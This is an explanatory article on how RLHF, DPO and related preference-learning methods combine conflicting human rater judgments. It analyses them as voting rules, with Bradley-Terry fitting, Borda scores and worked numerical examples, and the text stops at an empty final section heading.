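# How preference learning methods aggregate disagreement among human raters

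## How conflicting comparisons are turned into one model

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model towards the answers people prefer. It comes after pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next word in a large body of text. A model that has only been pretrained is as likely to continue a question as to answer it. So developers show people, called raters, a prompt with two or more responses, ask which response is best, and train the model to make responses of the chosen kind more likely. Raters often disagree, and developers train the same model on all their choices.

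There are two main methods for turning the comparisons into a finished model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT, builds a separate model that scores responses, then trains the language model to score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in 2023, fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate scoring model. Both methods combine many judgments into one model, roughly as an election combines many votes into one result, and a growing group of researchers now analyses them with social choice theory, the mathematics of voting.

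Preference learning is one part of the training that follows pretraining. In the regularly revised textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) distinguishes it from instruction tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Preference learning deals mostly with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, so it is the stage where two raters can most easily disagree without either being wrong. Developers also mix human comparisons with judgments from other AI models, in proportions that outsiders do not know.

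### Collecting the comparisons

The classic procedure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so some 33,000 prompts produced at least six times as many comparisons. The team wrote that the result reflected "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves.

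Other projects ask raters to rate how strongly they prefer one response on a scale. On a five-point scale, a rater can mark response A as much better, slightly better, tied, slightly worse or much worse than B. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. But as Lambert notes, developers usually reduce these answers to a binary signal before training, so slight and strong preferences for A look the same in the training data.

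Most datasets also hide disagreement because only one rater sees each prompt. Examples include Anthropic's public set of 169,352 comparisons and PRISM, a set from 1,500 raters that researchers built to capture diverse views. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released a set of 233,319 comparisons in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. They describe it as the first preference dataset with such overlap. Without overlap, no row of the data contradicts another, but raters' preferences still conflict in training. The model generalises across similar prompts, so one rater's preference for brevity on one prompt counteracts another rater's preference for detail on a similar one.

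When several people judge the same pair, they often disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd raters and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed 50.1 percent of the time, including cases where one chose a winner and the other called a tie. On pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd raters did too, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Jha treats that figure as a lower bound because these pairs are easier to judge. Raters also disagree when they score responses one at a time. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found some variation in 85.3 percent of cases on a five-point scale, though exact agreement is harder to reach on such a scale.

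If raters disagree because they make mistakes about a shared standard, almost any sensible averaging will work given enough data, but if their tastes differ, more data only measures the split more precisely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, read samples of disagreements from MultiPref and a second dataset, HelpSteer2, and sorted them by cause. Length was the most frequent cause, playing a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref cases and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 cases. Errors in a response played a part in 14 and 24 percent. The samples were small and the categories overlap, but it seems clear that much of the disagreement would remain however careful the raters were.

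### From comparisons to scores

Standard methods train one model on all raters' comparisons without identifying who made each comparison, though a developer could in principle train a separate model for each rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context" and illustrates it with a chatbot for college applicants. Most of the chatbot's users come from well-off families and prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a minority need that information. Income affects every comparison but is not included in the data, so the fitted model has to rank the two kinds of response the same way for everyone.

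The usual tool for finding that order is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each response a single score. Fix a prompt, and write r(A) for the score of response A. The model then assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 0.41 means 60 to 40, and a gap of 2.2 means 90 to 10. Only gaps matter: add 5 to every score and no prediction changes.

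The probability on the left may describe a single rater, or a typical one, who usually picks the better response but sometimes makes a mistake. It may instead be a win rate, the share of raters who prefer A to B, with each rater certain of their preference. The formula and the fitting procedure are the same in both cases, which is one reason engineers rarely consider which meaning applies when they train a model.

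To fit the scores, developers minimise the logistic loss. Each comparison adds the term

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

to the total. The term is close to zero when the winner's score is far above the loser's, and it grows as the scores point the wrong way. Suppose three of five raters prefer A to B. Three terms then push the gap r(A) − r(B) up and two push it down, and the total is smallest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) equals 0.6, at a gap of 0.41. With two responses, then, the scores reproduce the split exactly.

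With three responses, Bradley-Terry scores may not be able to match every win rate. There are three win rates to match but only two independent score gaps, because the gap between A and C always equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If A beats B by 60 to 40 and also beats C by 60 to 40, scores that match both results must put B and C level. If every rater prefers B to C, no set of scores fits all three results, and minimizing the loss produces a compromise among them. The fitting procedure then functions as a voting rule, whether or not anyone intended it to.

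Some developers settle part of the conflict even earlier by taking a majority vote on each pair and training only on the winner, so a 60 to 40 split and a 100 to 0 split look identical in the training data. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report that many prominent systems have done this, and they point out that it changes the voting rule. The mathematics of both methods is easier to follow if every individual verdict stays in the data.

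### RLHF step by step

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning. Raters or contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the developers train the pretrained model to imitate those answers. The resulting model is the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule of behaviour. Here it means the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, where π(y) is the probability that the model produces response y.

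The developers next sample responses from this model, collect comparisons, and fit a reward model with the logistic loss. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been changed to output one number for a given prompt and response. Because it is a neural network rather than a table of scores, it also scores responses that no rater has seen, which the last step depends on.

In that last step the language model generates responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

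average of r(y) over responses from π − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from it. KL is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The weight β sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers use the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

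If training reached the exact maximum, the resulting policy would have a simple form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response starts from its old probability, gains or loses according to its score, and then shares in the rescaling. (Some authors, Halpern and colleagues among them, write β for the inverse of this weight, so that a large β means a weak penalty.)

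The formula shows how much the outcome depends on β. Suppose the pair on which raters split 60 to 40, with its score gap of 0.41, contains the only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives each half the probability. At β = 1, the trained policy produces A 60 percent of the time, matching the split among raters. At β = 0.1, the same scores lead it to produce A about 98 percent of the time, so a modest majority among raters becomes near-certainty in the policy. The outcome also depends on the reference policy. If that policy had given A 10 percent and B 90 percent, the same scores would raise A to only 14 percent at β = 1 and to about 86 percent at β = 0.1.

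### DPO, and two meanings of "direct"

RLHF is laborious. It keeps several large models in memory, and it has to generate text throughout the reinforcement learning step. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the ideal policy also works in reverse. Given a policy and its reference policy, one can work out which scores that policy would be ideal for. Up to a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt, the score of response y is

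β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

They call this the implicit reward. A response has a high implicit score if the model now produces it more often than the reference policy did. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the reward model's, so each comparison adds

−log σ( β · log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − β · log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)) )

and the developers minimise the total by adjusting the language model itself. There is no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, and the model generates no text while it trains. The data can be a fixed file of old comparisons.

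Each training step raises the probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, by an amount that depends on how wrong the current implicit scores are. When raters disagree about responses A and B, some comparisons raise A's probability and others raise B's. These updates balance once the gap in implicit scores matches the split among raters, at least if the model can adjust that pair freely. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum under suitable assumptions. In their experiments with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with PPO. Researchers dispute whether the two methods still agree when those assumptions fail.

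DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons, but it still gives every response a score, which is implicit in the policy, and it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Another family of methods does without scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLHF, in which developers first train a preference model that takes in two responses at once and estimates the win rate of one against the other. They then train the policy towards the equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the response raters prefer. This procedure doesn't require the responses to fit a single ranking. NLHF therefore differs more from RLHF than DPO does, even though NLHF trains a separate model and DPO does not. Critics of "reward models" may object to the separate network, which DPO drops, or to giving each response one number, which DPO still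 does.

### Some terms from voting theory

Comparing these methods as voting rules requires a few definitions. Responses play the part of candidates, and raters play the part of voters.

The Borda score of a response is its average win rate against the responses it meets. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent way of counting votes in the eighteenth century. In the classical version, described in Stanford's online textbook chapter *Aggregation*, each voter ranks all the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. The score rewards broad acceptability, so a response that nearly everyone places second can outscore one that many people place first and many others last. It is relevant to language models because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, Bradley-Terry scores rank responses exactly as their Borda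 scores do.

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to every other response in head-to-head comparisons. One may not exist, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every individual has a consistent ranking. Scores cannot represent such a majority cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which the same 23 ballots elect a different candidate under each of three respectable voting rules. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those votes, elects A. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority,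 A's over B, and elects B.

No rule avoids every objection of this sort. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered methods that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. He required the collective ranking to place A above B whenever everyone does, and to order A and B based only on how individuals rank those two. Only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meets both conditions. Borda gives up the second, and any other acceptable rule has to give up something too. So does a training method that ranks responses, though its designers may not have deliberately chosen what to give up.

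### Five raters and three responses

A small example without a cycle is enough to distinguish the main views. Five raters compare three answers to a question. A is short, B is long and thorough, and C is a clumsily written version of B. Three raters like brevity and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other two like detail and rank them B, C, A. All five agree that C is worse than B.

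| Response | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. B has the highest Borda score because its unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. No set of Bradley-Terry scores can match these win rates.

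There is a case for both leading responses. Three of the five raters rank A first, but the other two rank it last, while nobody ranks B lower than second. However, B's lead in Borda score depends on C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A leads on Borda score too, by 0.6 to 0.4. The difficulty with choosing A is that the comparisons don't record how strongly each rater prefers one response to another. If the three who like brevity are nearly indifferent and the two who like detail find A useless, a bare majority is a poor guide to how well A serves all five, and the data would not show this.

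To compare the training routes on such a case, we need to use the same comparisons, reference policy and β for each. The response that a trained model produces most often may be the most common because the reference policy already made it likely, as the figures for different starting points showed. The ratio π(y) / π_ref(y) shows the effect of the raters, so the response that training favours is the one with the highest ratio. We can then check whether the routes favour the same response and whether it is the one that should win.

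## The case that both training routes apply the same voting rule

Several researchers who study preference learning as a form of voting hold that RLHF and DPO resolve disagreements among raters in the same way. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse RLHF and extend their results to DPO. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, start with DPO and extend their results to RLHF. If they are right, developers can choose between the two methods on cost and convenience, and any criticism of how one weighs votes applies to the other. They argue first that fitting Bradley-Terry scores ranks responses by Borda score, and then that DPO fits the same scores.

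### Why the scores follow the Borda order

Take one prompt and a fixed set of responses, and suppose raters compare every pair equally often. Write p(y, z) for the win rate of response y against response z. Suppose also that the model can give each response any score at all. Fitting then means choosing the scores that minimise

sum over pairs of: −p(y, z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(z, y) · log σ(r(z) − r(y))

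The slope of −log σ(t) is σ(t) − 1. A little algebra shows that a small increase in r(y) changes the loss at the rate

sum over rivals z of: σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z)

Here σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the win rate that the model predicts for y against z, and p(y, z) is the rate in the data. The loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it is lowest where this slope is zero for every response:

sum over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z of p(y, z)

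Each response's predicted wins therefore add up to its observed wins. The model may be wrong about a particular pair, but each response's errors sum to zero across its pairs. The observed total is the response's Borda score multiplied by its number of rivals.

It remains to show that a larger win total means a higher score, which Halpern and colleagues do in a few lines. Add to both sides an imaginary match of y against itself, counted as half a win. The left-hand side becomes f(r(y)), where

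f(t) = sum over all responses z of σ(t − r(z))

The function f is the same for every response and rises with t, so B has a higher score than A exactly when B has more wins.

In the five-rater example each response takes part in ten comparisons, of which A wins six, B seven and C two. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a slow but reliable way to find the scores, which the mathematician Lester Ford published in 1957. Give each response a strength, the exponential of its score, and start all strengths at 1. Then replace each strength by the response's wins divided by

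sum over rivals of: number of comparisons / (own strength + rival's strength)

and repeat. The first round gives strengths of 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Further rounds widen the gaps a little, and with A's score fixed at 0, B's settles at about 0.31 and C's at about −1.24.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| C over A | 40% | 22% |

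The fit lowers all three rates by the same 18 points. The totals stay the same, because A gains against C what it loses against B, and likewise for the others. But the fitted model predicts that most raters prefer B to A, although three of the five prefer A.

### A result from chess

The mathematics comes from tournament chess. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, Zermelo (1929) proposed a model for rating players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. It is now called the Bradley-Terry model, after Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928* (he dates the paper a year earlier than the journal does), explains that Zermelo also proved that when all players meet equally often, their fitted strengths put them in the same order as their total scores. Ford proved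 this again in 1957, apparently without knowing of Zermelo's paper.

This result was reassuring for chess because it meant the new method agreed with the ordinary tournament table. Halpern and colleagues trace the later history. The early authors assumed that the model had generated the results, and therefore that every player had one true strength. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues stated the result in nearly its present form in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (2009). In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF with raters who want different things, where there may be no true score to find. The proof still works because it doesn't assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The scores always reproduce the win totals, but they reproduce every win rate only if the model is correct.

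### The same scores inside DPO

DPO scores each response y by its implicit reward, r̂(y) = β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). Gölz and colleagues point out that each comparison adds −log σ(r̂(winner) − r̂(loser)) to the DPO loss, the same term that a reward model is trained to minimise.

The two searches also cover the same possibilities. Every policy that gives each response some probability yields a set of scores, and any scores r define a policy π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z. The implicit scores of that policy are r(y) − β · log Z, and the constant drops out because the loss depends only on gaps between scores. Both searches therefore reach the same lowest loss at the same gaps, and DPO ends at the policy that this formula gives for the best-fitting scores. RLHF reaches the same policy when it maximises those scores under a KL penalty of weight β. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO assuming a single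 Bradley-Terry model. Gölz and colleagues show that the equivalence still holds when raters have different preferences, because the substitution does not depend on whose votes they are.

Shirali and colleagues ask, "If DPO were the answer, what would the question be?" Their partial answer is that, with enough data, the ratio π(y) / π_ref(y) ranks responses by Borda score. For the five raters, with a reference policy that gives each response a third of the probability, a model trained by either route produces B 51 percent of the time at β = 1. It produces A, which three of the five raters like best, 38 percent of the time, and C 11 percent. At β = 0.1, it produces B about 95 percent of the time and A nearly all the rest.

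Stanford's textbook chapter makes two claims about the link between DPO and Borda that the proof doesn't support. It describes DPO as raising responses in proportion to their Borda scores, but only the order matches. B's Borda score is 1.17 times A's, while DPO makes B 1.36 times as likely as A at β = 1 and 21 times as likely at β = 0.1. The chapter also lists a correct Bradley-Terry model among the conditions, but the proof doesn't require one.

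### What the equivalence assumes

The claim that the two routes yield the same policy, and that this policy follows the Borda order, depends on several assumptions:

- The reward model can give each response any score, and the language model can adopt any distribution over responses. Real networks have less freedom, which is where critics of the equivalence begin.
- Both routes use the same comparisons and the same reference policy, and training finds the exact optimum at each step.
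- The β in DPO equals the weight on RLHF's KL penalty.
- The reference policy gives every response some probability.
- The loss has a finite minimum.
- Raters compare all pairs equally often, or developers draw the two responses in each pair independently from one distribution. In the second case the Borda score gives more weight to rivals that appear more often, so the choice of which responses to sample affects the result.

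DPO and RLHF can apply the same voting rule without producing the same policy. If DPO used β = 0.1 and RLHF used β = 1, the policies would differ greatly in how often they produced B, but both would raise B most, then A, then C. When some pairs are compared more often than others, the shared rule can differ from Borda, but the two routes remain equivalent because the substitution works for any set of comparisons.

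Without the condition on the reference policy, the two routes can favour different responses. Suppose the reference policy could never produce C. A developer using RLHF could still fit the reward model to all the comparisons, and B would outscore A because of its wins over C. DPO could not use the comparisons with C, because the log-ratio for C would be undefined. In the remaining comparisons, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so DPO would favour A. In principle a language model gives every string at least a tiny probability, so the problem rarely arises in this exact form.

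Butler and Whelan cite Ford's exact condition for a finite minimum, which is that the responses cannot be divided into two groups with one winning every comparison against the other. The five-rater example meets this condition because B beats C unanimously, but C wins two comparisons against A, and A wins three against B. If all five raters put C last, the loss would keep falling as C's score fell, so C would have no best score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to prevent this and prove that the penalty preserves the Borda order, a guarantee that a developer who stops training early instead does not have.

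### What the loss keeps from the votes

A further property of the logistic loss holds even when the models are not free to take any form. It follows from the identity

log σ(x) − log σ(−x) = x

If a rater who preferred y to z switches to preferring z, the loss rises by r(y) − r(z), whatever the other votes are. Suppose three votes form a circle, with one for A over B, one for B over C and one for C over A. Reversing them changes the loss by r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), which sum to zero, so the total loss stays the same.

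In general, the loss over all comparisons equals

−(sum over responses of: wins(y) · r(y)) + (sum over comparisons of: log(exp r(y) + exp r(z)))

The second sum depends on which pairs the raters compared, not on which response won. If the pairs are held fixed, the votes therefore affect the loss only through each response's number of wins. This is true whether the scores are free numbers, the output of a neural network, or DPO's implicit scores. Two sets of votes with the same win totals give the same loss at every setting of the network's weights. RLHF's second step doesn't change this, because it uses the reward model and not the votes themselves.

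The 23 ballots that Conitzer and colleagues use to separate three voting rules contain a majority cycle. Reversing one vote on each pair removes the cycle:

| | Original ballots | One vote reversed on each pair |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12 to 11 | 11 to 12 |
| B against C | 13 to 10 | 12 to 11 |
| C against A | 15 to 8 | 14 to 9 |
| Total wins for A, B and C | 20, 24, 25 | 20, 24, 25 |

Voters with consistent rankings could produce the second column: nine rank B > A > C, three rank B > C > A, and eleven rank C > A > B. B then beats both A and C and is the first choice of 12 of the 23 voters. Neither RLHF nor DPO can distinguish this electorate from the one with the cycle, and with unrestricted scores both methods favour C in either case.

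If two of the five raters instead rank A, B, C, two rank B, A, C and one ranks C, B, A, the win totals are still six for A, seven for B and two for C. Training gives the same result as in the original example, even though B, not A, now beats both rivals by majority.

Where a dataset has only one comparison per prompt, the totals show which answer won each comparison, so strictly speaking no information is lost. But to the extent that a model scores all short answers alike and all detailed answers alike, the result depends on how often each kind of answer wins across many prompts, and a cycle among kinds of answer does not show up in those totals.

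This information is lost in the fitting and could be kept with the same data, since the two columns of the table have different win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that win rates are enough to apply Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, so a developer with only pairwise comparisons is not limited to Borda. They also show that, among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, Borda is the only one that win rates can determine.

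If developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, both routes follow Copeland's rule instead, as Halpern and colleagues note, because a response's wins are then the pairs in which a majority preferred it. A would come first among the five raters' responses, but its score would have no finite optimum because A would win every majority vote.

### How special the logistic loss is

Bühlmann and Huber proved in 1963 that the Bradley-Terry model is the only model of its kind with the win-total property. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives a version of the argument for models in which each comparison depends only on the strengths of the two items. If win totals contain all the information in the data about those strengths, then reversing a circle of three votes must leave the likelihood unchanged, and the Bradley-Terry formula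 follows from that requirement. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, lacks the property, though Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits.

They also describe a result that could support using the logistic loss. Many tables of win rates share the same totals, and the Bradley-Terry fit selects the one with the greatest entropy, roughly the one that adds the fewest assumptions. This is sensible if departures from a single ranking are mostly noise, but if they come from settled differences among raters, as in the five-rater example, the fit discards a real majority.

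Dropping the Bradley-Terry model does not necessarily mean leaving Borda behind. In 2023 Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimisation, or IPO, a direct method that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. Let d be the winner's log-ratio, log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), minus the loser's. Each comparison adds

(d − c)²

where c = 1 / (2β), with β again the weight on the KL penalty. Training thus pushes the winner ahead by a fixed margin. If the rater had chosen the other response, the term would have been (−d − c)², and the difference between the two is 4cd. Changing a vote again alters the loss in direct proportion to the gap, so the same cancellation occurs around a circle of votes, and IPO too depends only on win totals.

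When policies are unrestricted and all pairs are equally frequent, IPO is even more closely linked to Borda than DPO is. Setting the slope of IPO's loss to zero gives log-ratios that increase linearly with the Borda score, which fits Shirali and colleagues' description of IPO as using the Borda count for its objective. For the five raters and a uniform reference policy, IPO produces B 38 percent of the time, A 35 percent and C 27 percent at β = 1, and 65, 33 and 2 percent at β = 0.1. These preferences are milder than DPO's because Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far apart the log-ratios can move, while Bradley-Terry scores have no such limit. The squared loss also has a finite minimum when raters are unanimous. IPO and DPO therefore both favour the Borda winner, but to different degrees.

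## The case that the two routes give different results in practice

Engineers who try both routes often get different results. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) cite comparisons from universities, companies and open-source projects in which a reward model followed by reinforcement learning beat direct fitting on a fixed dataset. They also prove that the two routes should perform equally well under ideal conditions, chiefly that the reward model and the policy can express the same scores, so some of those conditions must fail in practice. But a gap that appears even when all raters agree is not evidence that the routes handle disagreement differently. For each failed condition, researchers therefore need to check whether disagreement causes the failure, worsens it or is unrelated to it.

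### Policies and reward models with limited freedom

A network with a fixed number of weights cannot produce every probability distribution over responses. When training makes one response more likely, it also changes the probabilities of others that share its wording or style. DPO's scores are computed from the policy, so they have the same limits, while the limits on RLHF's reward model may be looser or tighter.

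*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works through the combinations. It assumes one true score function and unlimited data, and judges a policy by RLHF's objective, computed with the true scores.

| | Policy can reach the optimum | Policy cannot reach the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can express the true scores | Both routes reach it | RLHF does as well or better |
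| Reward model cannot express them | DPO does as well or better | Equal if both can express the same scores, otherwise either can win |

The example for the top right cell has two equally good responses, each with true score r, and a bad one with score 0. The policy's features place the bad response halfway between the good ones, so its log-ratio is always the average of theirs. DPO's loss would fall if the bad response's log-ratio dropped below both of the others, but an average can't be lower than both. Tilting the policy towards one good response reduces the loss on that response's comparisons but increases it by more on the other's, so DPO leaves the policy where it started, whatever r and β are.

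RLHF learns the correct scores and then searches for the best available policy. That policy can favor one of the good responses, because doing so also takes probability from the bad one. With a uniform reference policy, this improves the objective once β falls below a third of r, and as β shrinks further, nearly all the probability goes to a single good response. The scores don't determine which one. If the two good responses tie because half the raters prefer each, RLHF avoids the bad response by arbitrarily favoring one half of the raters. The measure that Shi and colleagues use counts this simply as an improvement.

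The result reverses if the restricted features apply to the reward model instead of the policy. The reward model then gives all three responses the same score, so RLHF leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO finds the optimum.

Shi and colleagues think the policy is more likely to be the weaker model. A reward model judges a finished response, while a policy has to choose each token (a word or part of one) based on how good the whole response is likely to be, which is more complicated to represent. But developers sometimes use a reward model much smaller than the policy. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. In experiments with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, RLHF did better when the team froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model. These experiments used an online version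 of DPO, which gathers new comparisons during training. An existing reward model replaced the human raters, so there was no disagreement among raters to aggregate.

The five-rater example shows the effect of such a limit when raters disagree. Suppose the policy cannot tell the short answer A from the clumsy answer C and has to give them equal probability. Take β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. DPO then has to give A and C the same score. B wins seven of its ten comparisons with them, so DPO sets B's score log(7/3), or 0.85, above theirs and produces B 54 percent of the time. RLHF first fits separate scores of 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. Since the policy must treat A and C alike, only their average of −0.62 matters in the second step. B's score is 0.93 above that average, and RLHF produces B 56 percent of the time.

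So the two routes give slightly different results, but not because the raters disagree. A single indecisive rater whose choices gave the same win totals on the same pairs would produce the same 54 and 56 percent, because the loss depends on the votes only through those totals.

### When the choice of pairs decides the result

Limits on what the policy can express do more damage when some pairs are much more common than others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the policy whose scores come closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. These weights matter only when the policy can't express the true scores exactly, in which case they determine which errors remain.

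Their example has a best, a middling and a bad response, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and produces these responses with probabilities proportional to exp(−θ), exp(θ) and 1, so it can make the middling response more likely only by making the best one less likely. If most comparisons are between the middling and bad responses, DPO fits them by increasing θ, which makes the best response less likely.

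If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens once the middling-against-bad pair is about 3.65 times as common as each of them. When it is ten times as common and β = 1, DPO lowers the probability of the best response from 33 percent to 21 percent. RLHF with the correct scores and the same restricted policy raises it to about 66 percent. The data are unlimited and come from a single score function, so disagreement among raters again does not cause the difference.

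Disagreement among raters makes RLHF, too, sensitive to how often each pair is compared. When one set of scores explains all the win rates, an unrestricted reward model recovers it however often each pair occurs. No set of scores explains the five raters' votes, so the fit depends on these frequencies even with no limit on either model. When all pairs are equally common, B leads A by 0.31. If raters compare A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B tie, and at ten times as often, A leads B by 0.31. The order reverses at the same point in both routes. Conflict among raters therefore removes an advantage RLHF has in the example from Gopalan and colleagues, where the lopsided data did not have to affect the reward model.

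Their proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an extra adjustable number to the score of each response in the data. These numbers can account for differences that the policy cannot express, but a penalty keeps them from accounting for any that would change the best available policy. For the five raters, the extra numbers would be +0.62 for A and −0.62 for C. The policy would then have to fit only the gap of 0.93 between B and the other two, which gives the same 56 percent as RLHF. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, training on a general preference dataset raised accuracy on the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro from 25.4 to 27.1 percent with DPO and to 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. The test did not include RLHF, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from closing the gap between the routes.

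The conflict would remain even with a more capable model. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a fitted model's remaining loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from votes that no single set of scores can match. Richer internal features shrink the first part but can enlarge the second, because they separate responses whose majority preferences form a cycle, which a coarser model would treat as the same. Dong, Yu and Poupart show that a similar split holds for DPO.

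In their experiments, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. This probably comes from the fitting process, since a scoring function can always ignore extra detail and do no worse. In their three-response example, the responses form a cycle in which each wins two thirds of the votes against the next. The best scores are equal, and the lowest achievable total loss is the same with coarse or rich features. The two routes could give different results if the reward model and the policy each fail to distinguish different groups of responses, because each would then resolve a slightly different set of conflicts.

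### Learning from a limited number of comparisons

Real datasets are finite, and one route may need more comparisons than the other to reach the same result. Swamy and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for RLHF's better record. When it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, as it is for many tasks, the comparisons may be enough to learn a fairly simple reward model. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple reward models, while DPO has to search all policies.

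They tested rival explanations on a summarisation task with the Pythia family of models, using DPO's optimiser throughout so that a difference in algorithms could not explain the results. These included better control of the distance from the reference policy and a computational benefit from fresh samples. They found evidence that none of the rivals is a complete explanation, though they say they cannot conclusively rule out some contribution.

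Shi and colleagues prove a difference in data needs for one case. A model writes two tokens, and the true score depends on only k of d possible features, with k much smaller than d. From n comparisons, a reward model can reach an error of about k·log(d)/n, while no way of fitting DPO's policy can do better than about d/n once n is large. If ten of 1,000 features matter, these rates are 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The policy does worse because its score for the first token must also account for what the reference policy is likely to write next, which makes that score depend on the otherwise irrelevant features.

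The faster rate requires a fitting method that caps the number of features in use, which ordinary reward model training does not do. The version that a computer can run efficiently has the slower guarantee of √(k·log(d)/n). In the experiments, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models still ranked responses better than DPO's implicit scores did, and this advantage appeared as the amount of data shrank.

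The two routes can give different results even when raters agree, but disagreement probably widens the gap. It takes roughly a hundred votes to tell a 60 to 40 split from an even one with reasonable confidence, and far fewer to recognise a 90 to 10 split. A route that needs more data will therefore have more trouble with contested questions. Neither team varied the amount of disagreement to measure this effect. Swamy and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model for most of their analysis, although they say it is "not a reasonable assumption when data is aggregated across raters".

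### Responses that no rater compared

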